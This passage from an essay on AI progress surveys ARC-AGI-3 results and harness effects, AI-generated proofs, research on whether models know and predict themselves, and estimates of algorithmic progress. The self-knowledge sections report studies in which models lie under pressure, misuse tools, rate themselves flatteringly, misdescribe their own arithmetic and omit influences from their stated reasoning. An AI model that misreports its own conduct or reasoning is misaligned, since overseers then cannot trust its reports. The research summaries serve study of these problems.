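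The score for a level is the number of actions people need divided by the number the model takes, squared. If people need 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, so a model that matched people on the first level of every such game but completed no others would score 6.7%. At release, the best model scored 0.50%.

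The score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can calculate for any length of time between moves without losing points. Like Chollet's formula, the score therefore measures how much experience a model needs and ignores compute.

Less than six months after the release of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Astra also recorded the rules of each game in its own shorthand. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order.

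This result matters because ARC Prize had said in advance that a system would beat the test by matching people's action efficiency on games it had never seen. The foundation also admits that it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI. Critics of scaling seldom commit to a test in advance.

### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that shows the game to a model and sends the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's private reasoning between moves and compress the history when it gets long. The table shows the score on 55 private games and the total cost at three of the six reasoning settings.

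| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The best Provider Adapter run cost about $342 a game, less than the best Standard run at about $475. Cost is an imperfect measure of compute, but the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses. More compute therefore can't explain the adapter's higher score, and the parameters were the same. The difference was in the part of the algorithm that runs the trained model. Both runs cost much more than human players, whom the foundation paid about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

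OpenAI had found the cause in July while investigating the low scores of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both problems, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

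Some press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly points out that the two models had used different harnesses, but its headline goes too far, because most of the improvement came from the model. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Sol reached only 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning, on games that were easier than the private ones.

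ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. But people taking the test keep their train of thought between moves, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their situation.

A harness can also contain human knowledge about a particular game. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that the models could read the grids well enough but lacked a strategy, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning. If that is right, the low scores in March partly reflected the difficulty of seeing shapes in a table of numbers and understated how well the models could learn.

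### Real learning or targeted training

ARC Prize believes Astra represents "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim it is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. ARC Prize had also warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The sceptical explanation is that OpenAI prepared Astra for this kind of game. The company was studying the benchmark closely in July, about five weeks before it released the model. It could have generated thousands of similar games for training, and only OpenAI knows whether it did. If it did, the private games would have been new to Astra only in their details. Chollet recommended in 2019 that nobody be able to practise for an intelligence test, but it is hard to stop developers from imitating a format they can see.

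Under Chollet's definition, knowledge of particular game mechanics is a prior, so it lowers the intelligence that a given score demonstrates. But he writes that general strategies for learning "*are* intelligence", and that a test should not correct for them. If practice taught Astra to try each control once and to test its guesses in few moves, then by Chollet's account the training made it more intelligent, at least within games. The scores do not distinguish better learning strategies from knowledge of game mechanics, because nobody has measured how much Astra already knew about the private games. A test in an unfamiliar format would help, if developers had not seen it before they trained the model.

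The foundation argues more broadly that reasoning models work well only where the pretrained model has enough knowledge of a field and a program can check the answers, whereas human reasoning is not bound by such knowledge. This overstates the contrast, because human reasoning can also depend on familiar knowledge. In a logic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people fail when the rule concerns letters and numbers, but most succeed when a rule of the same form concerns who may drink alcohol.

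These tests cover a narrow kind of learning. *PotARCin* (2026) stresses that skill acquisition in ARC means inferring a rule within one task, not learning that continues from one task to the next. An ARC-AGI-3 game lasts longer than a puzzle, but it still takes a person minutes, whereas learning a job takes months. The results show that present systems can acquire small new skills from very little experience, but not that scaling alone produced this ability, because reasoning training changed and context management improved along with scale. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) maintained that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI".

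### New results in mathematics

Unsolved problems offer another way to test whether a model can do more than reproduce what it knows, because it cannot simply recall a proof that nobody has written. Most problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark have answers that their writers already know, but the hundreds of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős are supposed to have no known answers.

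In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found published solutions he had not known about, which made the result a useful literature search rather than new mathematics. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, produced a proof for problem 728. It was checked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify line by line. The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved more or less autonomously and knew of no earlier solution.

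The claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is much bigger. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that it can. In the example, as described in The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, a fluid starts at rest, and a smooth external force sets up a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. The official rules allow such a force, but the proof does not settle whether a flow can break down without one.

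Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the Navier-Stokes problem as solved. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* was more cautious, reporting that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted it. Another AI model had taken 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. A successful Lean check makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches Clay's problem. Clay could not award the prize before late 2028, because its rules require two years between publication and an award, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

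Some of the doubts concern where the ideas came from. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that mathematicians were also exchanging rumours about the proof's origins, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Alpöge and Buckmaster's result turned out to concern the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI acknowledges that they reached it first. Even so, hearing that a related problem has been solved helps a developer decide where to use its compute.

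### The exponential time hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the number of steps needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of finding settings for n on-off switches that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. The best methods known before the announcements took about 1.31ⁿ steps, which is still exponential but comes to less than a trillion for 100 switches.

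OpenAI claims to have an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version of the proof establishes a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the written paper does, but that this limit would still refute the exponential time hypothesis. The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so it does not settle whether P equals NP.

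According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, the two companies' models both produced nearly identical proofs on 16 October. At the end of October, no person had worked through all the material. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. Some academics object that OpenAI chose the experts itself. OpenAI announced a result in quantum field theory at the same time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* reports that the outside experts will write their own account before releasing the AI's proof, so other physicists cannot yet check it.

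### Whether a new proof is more than skill

If these proofs hold, they refute the claim that language models can only repeat what people have written. They are weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. A new proof requires a lot of generalisation, which raises the score in his formula, but the models had read most published mathematics and practised on an enormous number of problems, which lowers it. Human mathematicians also study for decades, though they read far less.

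Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, thinks AI excels at mathematics because it combines great persistence with an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He adds that models have overtaken the best people within a few years wherever they can check answers and practise thousands of times. The nearly identical disproofs fit this account, since they suggest that the necessary ideas were already in the literature for a good enough reader to combine. But much human mathematics also combines known ideas, and people do not usually call it mere skill.

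Readers also learn little from a proof about how its author found it. Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard, that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thought process, which he said is often more valuable than the solution. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing whether the model could accurately explain how it found the proof or identify which of its attempts were likely to fail.

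## Whether trained models can model themselves

A system that can identify which of its attempts are likely to fail has a limited self-model. Critics of scaling say that training a larger network on more text would not produce one without the right algorithm.

### Learning programs that stopped improving

The claim is older than language models. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that AI researchers commonly considered the idea of a machine improving itself without limit a "bootstrap fallacy". They based this on fifty years of programs that learned for a while and then stalled. The programs that came closest to unlimited self-improvement, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, used rules of thumb to search for interesting ideas. AM started from simple facts about sets and arrived at prime numbers. Eurisko could also rewrite its own rules, but both programs eventually stalled.

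Hall rejected the conclusion of the critics of scaling, although this history seems to support it. He argued that unlimited self-improvement must be possible, because science as a whole keeps learning even though each scientist eventually stops. It might take a community of machines, each as able as a research scientist. He also suggested that the stalled programs had lacked a self-referential part for building new concepts. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how a machine could copy itself by following a description of itself, and Hall thought a mind might need something similar.

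The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that a self arises from a "strange loop", in which the symbols a system uses to represent the world come to represent the system too. Some writers on AI forums list such loops among the few pieces still missing for AGI, and expect them to require clever design rather than more data. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) argues more broadly that intelligence consists of specialised parts that depend on one another, so enlarging one part cannot make up for a missing one.

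None of these arguments shows that training cannot produce the missing part. Lenat's programs started from a few hundred rules he wrote by hand, whereas training adjusts billions of parameters, so the point where his programs stalled is a poor guide to where a trained network would stall.

### What logic settles

Self-reference doesn't require a special mechanism. Consider this instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

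Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the quoted part. A program can obtain its own text in the same way and then use it in a calculation.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this is possible for any calculation. Let g(p, x) be a calculation that takes the text of a program, p, and some input, x. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program e for which, whatever the input,

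output of e on x = g(e, x)

If g counts the characters in p, then e counts its own characters. If g simulates p for a thousand steps, then e simulates itself for a thousand steps.

A diagonal argument shows that such self-knowledge has limits. Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect predictor, a program that always finishes and correctly predicts whether any other program will answer yes or no. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that does the following:

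1. It obtains its own text.
2. It runs the predictor on that text.
3. It gives the opposite answer.

The program answers no if the predictor's answer is yes, and yes if the predictor's answer is no. The predictor is wrong about this program, so it is not perfect. A system that tries to predict itself has the same problem. If it must answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be no?", it will be wrong either way. Hall mentions a similar construction, which forces a machine "to try to outwit itself".

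Both results apply beyond neural networks. Kleene's theorem covers every system that can run arbitrary programs, which in principle includes a transformer that can keep unlimited notes. The diagonal argument covers anything that computes, including people if a computer could simulate a brain. A person who resolves to do the opposite of whatever they predict will also be wrong about what they do.

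A useful self-model can also be far smaller than the system it describes. A model with 70 billion parameters probably has no room to store a copy of them all alongside everything else it has learned, but people have useful models of themselves without knowing the details of their synapses. Whether training produces a useful partial self-model is an empirical question, and experimental results differ between abilities.

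### Knowing what one knows

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models can judge their own answers in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They used models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and gave them three kinds of task:

- The model answered multiple-choice questions, and the group compared the probability it gave each option with how often that option was right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%.
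- The model wrote an answer and then estimated the probability that the answer was true.
- The group trained the model to estimate, from the question alone, its chance of answering correctly.

Larger models did better at judging their answers, and the largest were well calibrated when the questions were suitably formatted. The models could also estimate their chance of success from the question alone, and did this well on the kinds of question used in training. On new kinds, the estimates still helped separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but the probabilities were often too high or too low. The paper also cites an analysis of many models on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, which found that calibration improved with model size.

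A model could do well on these tests by recognising hard questions, since questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for others. Kadavath's group therefore compared two models trained on different mixtures of text. Each was somewhat more confident on questions that only it could answer. The difference was small, so most of what the models had learned was probably about the questions rather than themselves.

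Later training can damage this ability. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on part of the MMLU test rose from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after further training. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common tests also encourage bluffing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score.

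*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers, describes part of the mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one group of internal features makes the model decline to answer by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch that group off. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model normally replied that it didn't know who he was. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model made up a sport for him.

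These results contradict the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that no internal signal underlies a model's expressions of doubt. Such signals exist, become more accurate with scale and can affect what the model writes, though a particular statement of doubt may not depend on one. A system also needs something like these signals to solve long problems.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained models to answer questions about what they would do in hypothetical cases. For example, a model might be given an unfinished phrase and asked for the second letter of the word it would write next. They also trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to predict what the first would do.

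Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, predicted its own behaviour correctly about 49% of the time. GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour only about 32% of the time. Researchers then retrained a model to behave differently. Its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour more often than the old, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

The ability was narrow. Models did poorly before the special training, and the training didn't help them predict properties of longer answers. The success also has a simple explanation. A model can work out the next word internally, as if about to write it, and then report its second letter. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this gives a model access to information an outsider lacks, but point out that it doesn't require the model to represent anything about its own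 states. Working out the word also doesn't give the model any information about whether the word would be right.

GPT-4o may also have done worse because it differs from Llama in training and design. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) avoided this problem by comparing nearly identical models, and gave them no special training. In one test, the researchers asked 21 open models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model.

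*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they pick each token. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Other models made the same judgment from the sentence and prompt. The models could appear to introspect, but they had no reliable advantage over the others, since any reader can guess that a wild sentence came from a high temperature.

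Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce something that looks like self-prediction. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with particular words. The model could then say what its first or second word would be, although it had never practised answering questions about its own replies. The study restricted its answers to the 50 possible words, and a learned link between each question and its word would be enough to explain the result. These studies find a real but shallow ability that depends mainly on training, and they don't measure whether it grows with scale.

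### Describing one's own tendencies

Describing how one tends to behave is different from predicting a single word. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of choosing a gamble over a safe payment. The examples never called this choice risky, yet the fine-tuned model described its attitude to risk as bold. Another model, trained to write insecure code, reported that its code was insecure.

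The training data did not contain these descriptions, so the models must have learned them indirectly. But a simple change could produce both the behaviour and the description. Later that year, Atticus Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning in several experiments of this kind had mainly added one fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal calculation. If that vector makes both bold choices and the word "bold" more likely, the model can describe its behaviour without examining it.

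The largest test of ordinary self-descriptions, Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), found almost no self-knowledge. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as misusing tools, lying under pressure and giving in to a user. They tested six small and medium-sized models, and three leading ones both with and without reasoning. They measured how often each model showed each behaviour under different conditions and compared the results with predictions from several sources. The table shows the average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

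| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
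| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models predicted their behavior no more accurately when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user, it answered 0% for every subject, although it did give in, more often in some subjects than in others. Models also predicted flattering rates for themselves, about 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent on evaluations where a high rate is harmful.

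The leading models were not detectably better at describing themselves. The difference in correlation was 0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved in narrow ways, but the training also changed their behaviour, so they partly described how they had behaved before it.

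Blandfort and Pawar suggest why predicting its own behaviour is harder for a model than predicting a word. A model can calculate its next word at once, but the share of a hundred conversations in which it would give in to a user doesn't appear in any single calculation. A system could find that share by keeping and consulting a record of its behaviour, as people do with diaries and accounts.

Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which a different kind of self-description worked. Models were trained to make choices using random weights for different features, such as the price and size of a house, and later reported those weights fairly accurately. The models may have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences rather than observing themselves choose, but the information was not stated in the training text.

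### Noticing planted concepts

All of these tests leave some doubt about whether a model's answer depends on its internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by changing the state directly:

1. He recorded a model's internal numbers when the prompt asked about a particular word, and subtracted the average for other words. This left a vector representing the word.
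2. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one.
3. In some trials, he added the vector to the numbers in one layer while the model processed the question and wrote its reply.
4. He counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word, and then identified it correctly.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported one. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes cannot explain the result. But the models often added details about how the thought felt, which Lindsey could not check.

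In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model normally called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the earlier part of the calculation, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text.

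The effect of scale was unclear. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study, but among the others, detection did not closely follow capability. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found a clearer trend in six small open models. All those with more than a billion parameters did better than chance, and in one test that involved comparing the strengths of injections, three Gemma models scored about 85%, 90% and 95%, from smallest to largest.

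Training had a larger effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) followed the open model OLMo through its training stages. After pretraining, and again after training on worked examples, OLMo could not distinguish injections from ordinary trials. The ability first appeared with preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. When the researchers shuffled which answer in each pair counted as better, the ability almost disappeared. The training procedure changed between stages, while the architecture stayed the same.

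The same study found that some internal features in the model Gemma 3 produce the answer "no" by default. The model detects an injection when other features respond to the disturbance and switch these off. Training a model to refuse some requests appears to strengthen the tendency to answer "no". Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar pattern in another open model, whose internal probabilities showed signs of an injection that its written answers denied.

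Singh and colleagues doubt that detecting an injection amounts to introspection. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody changed its internal numbers. Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) had detected injections well in the original test, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The models couldn't tell the two cases apart even when they had the option to answer that the prompt had been manipulated, so they may just be responding to anything unusual.

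Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard. They want evidence that a model has a separate mechanism for representing its own states, which no test of accuracy could provide. A simple alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high might always be right without representing its own state as such. The distinction matters for a theory of introspection, but the argument against scaling is that a self-model is necessary for noticing and repairing errors, and a reliable alarm could serve that purpose. Current models detect changes to their activations unreliably, and nobody has shown that this ability helps them solve problems.

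### A workspace for reportable concepts

Neuroscientists distinguish the small part of a brain's activity that a person can report from the much larger part that runs automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the examples of planning a shopping trip, which people can describe, and adjusting their posture, which they usually don't notice. In one influential theory, the reportable information sits in a global workspace that many parts of the brain can access.

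*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (July 2026), presents evidence that something similar develops in language models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which internal direction makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and together they work like a short list of words the model is ready to use.

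To test whether reports depend on this list, the group asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The list contained "soccer", and the model answered "soccer". When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "rugby". They then split the internal representations of many concepts into the part that lay in the workspace, about 6% or 7% of the total variation, and the rest. Swapping the workspace part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

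The model can also hold something in the workspace while doing another task. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared in its middle layers and "seven" in later ones, but it wrote neither. Larger models tended to do this better. Suppressing the workspace made complex reasoning much harder, but the model could still write fluently.

This is the best evidence that reportable representations help a model reason, but most of what the workspace holds is about the task rather than the model. Further training adds some signs of self-monitoring. When a model failed to keep a forbidden thought out of its workspace, the word "damn" appeared there. Gurnee's group also notes that the brain's workspace relies on signals that travel in loops, while the one it found in the model operates within a single pass. Scale and further training both seem to strengthen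 the workspace, but nobody designed the transformer to have one, which counts against the claim that designers have to build in such a mechanism.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory for the brain, examined Anthropic's work before publication. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several exchanges they had with Lindsey, during which Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions.

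### A wrong account of addition

The study that found the mechanism behind refusals also reports a clear failure of self-knowledge. The researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. The model combined them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

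The model had learned to add from examples and to explain addition from textbooks, and nothing in its training required the two to agree. It got the right sum without an accurate account of its method, so this kind of self-model isn't necessary for arithmetic. People also lack an accurate account of how they do most things, so general intelligence doesn't require one either. Yudkowsky observed in 2002 that people can remember a birthday party but not how their brain stored the memory. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave wrong explanations for their own choices.

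A model's false explanation of its own reasoning matters if someone relies on it. For example, a model that misdescribes how it reached a medical diagnosis could mislead a doctor who is trying to find a mistake. Its written chain of thought may be more informative, since the model uses those steps to reach its answer, but the model can also leave out what influenced that answer.

### Robots that learn their own shape

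Robots provide a clearer case of an explicit self-model, because engineers can compare the model with the robot's body. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that started without a description of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded what its sensors measured and generated several models of its body that fitted the data. It then chose the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, so that the result would rule out some of the models. After about sixteen movements, it used the best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its self-model and found another way to move.

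The designers had written the procedure for building and testing self-models, as the critics of scaling would recommend. But a neural network can also learn a robot's self-model from data. In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson had a robot arm make about 1,000 random movements and trained a network to predict the position of its hand. The arm could then plan how to pick up objects. When the researchers fitted it with a deformed part, it detected the change and learned a new self-model from a little more data.

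Robots can recover from damage without working out what has changed. Antoine Cully and colleagues showed this in 2015 with a six-legged robot. Before the damage, a computer had simulated the intact robot and stored thousands of ways for it to walk. After the researchers broke a leg, the robot tried a few of the most promising walks and usually took less than two minutes to find one that worked. It still relied on a model of its original body.

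Language models can also repair errors without predicting them. A program can run their code, Lean can check their proofs, and other copies can vote on their answers. These checks reduce the need for a self-model in mathematics and programming. When nobody can check an answer quickly, as in planning a business or learning an unfamiliar job, a system has to rely more on its own estimate of whether it is right.

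## How much of recent progress came from compute, data and algorithms

Voting, proof checkers, tools, better training methods and better data can all improve a system's results without a larger training run. Forecasters call these gains algorithmic progress. To measure it, they choose a level of ability, such as a test score, and compare how much training compute developers needed to reach it in different years. If the requirement falls from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³, the later methods have a compute-equivalent gain of 10, which is the multiplier in effective compute.

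*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technological progress. They work out how much growth extra workers and machines can explain, and attribute the rest to technology. The remainder contains everything nobody measured separately, which in AI includes better data and any errors in the compute figures.

### How fast the requirement falls

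*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports a 44-fold efficiency gain on image classifiers over seven years, which is the starting point for Cotra's efficiency assumption. It also cites an earlier review by Grace of chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem, in which better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as faster hardware. Grace thought those figures were optimistic, because problems that are improving quickly attract more attention.

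In 2024, Ho and colleagues used published results from hundreds of language models to estimate that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly threefold a year. Most later estimates are higher. The table gives several collected in an Epoch AI newsletter post, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one by Scher.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
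|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025, best guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

Progress of threefold a year compounds to a factor of about 700 over six years, and tenfold a year compounds to a factor of a million. The post's author guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and admits the guess might change from one day to the next.

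The ranges are wide because few developers publish their training compute and most tests become too easy within a few years. Comparing just two models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate of improvement continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of about 240 million.

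Some problems with these estimates would remain even with larger datasets. One study assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, but Whitfill objected that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, the statistics cannot reliably separate the effects of the two. Methods could be improving as much as nine times more slowly than estimated. Developers also train for the tests, so the measured gain may be larger than the gain on ordinary work.

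A simpler comparison still suggests rapid progress. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. The post uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in the GPT series to estimate that training efficiency improved by a factor of two to five each year.

### A method whose advantage grows with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which changes produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word positions saved 44%, by their measure of efficiency, and a newer activation function (the formula applied inside each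 layer) saved 17%. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%. The two largest gains, each a little under a factor of two, came from a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and from moving the step that keeps the internal numbers in a stable range.

Multiplying such gains together exaggerates the total. When the group reversed four changes at once, the older transformer needed 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, although the separate measurements implied 3.43 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

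The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 11 million for the LSTMs. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The group extrapolated this trend to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to GPT-3's training compute and far below the largest runs of 2025. They estimated a total gain of 21,400 over the LSTM, including a factor of two for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The change from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 846. The change from Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's accounts for a factor of almost 10, because Kaplan's wastes little compute in small models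 but increasingly more in large ones. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 91% of the total.

A rough calculation shows how this affects the split between compute and algorithms. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and grows 2.5-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, which is close to what the two measurements imply. At 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would then be about 10,000-fold. The table lists the compute an LSTM would need to do as well in each of four cases.

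| Method | Compute used (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Transformer | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| LSTM | 10²³ | 10²³ |
| Transformer | 10²³ | 10²⁷ |

The total gain from the first row to the last is a factor of 10¹². Counting the change of algorithm first credits the transformer with a factor of 6.3 and compute with the remaining 1.6 × 10¹¹. Counting the extra compute first credits compute with 10⁸ and the transformer with 10⁴. Neither order is more correct. The two counts differ by a factor of about 1,600, which appears only when a developer has both the transformer and the extra compute, so no measurement could assign it to one of them.

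The choice of baseline can also determine whether algorithms appear to improve at all. Suppose a series of mixture-of-experts transformers uses the same method and ever more compute. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% figure could predict years of algorithmic progress even if nobody has another idea.

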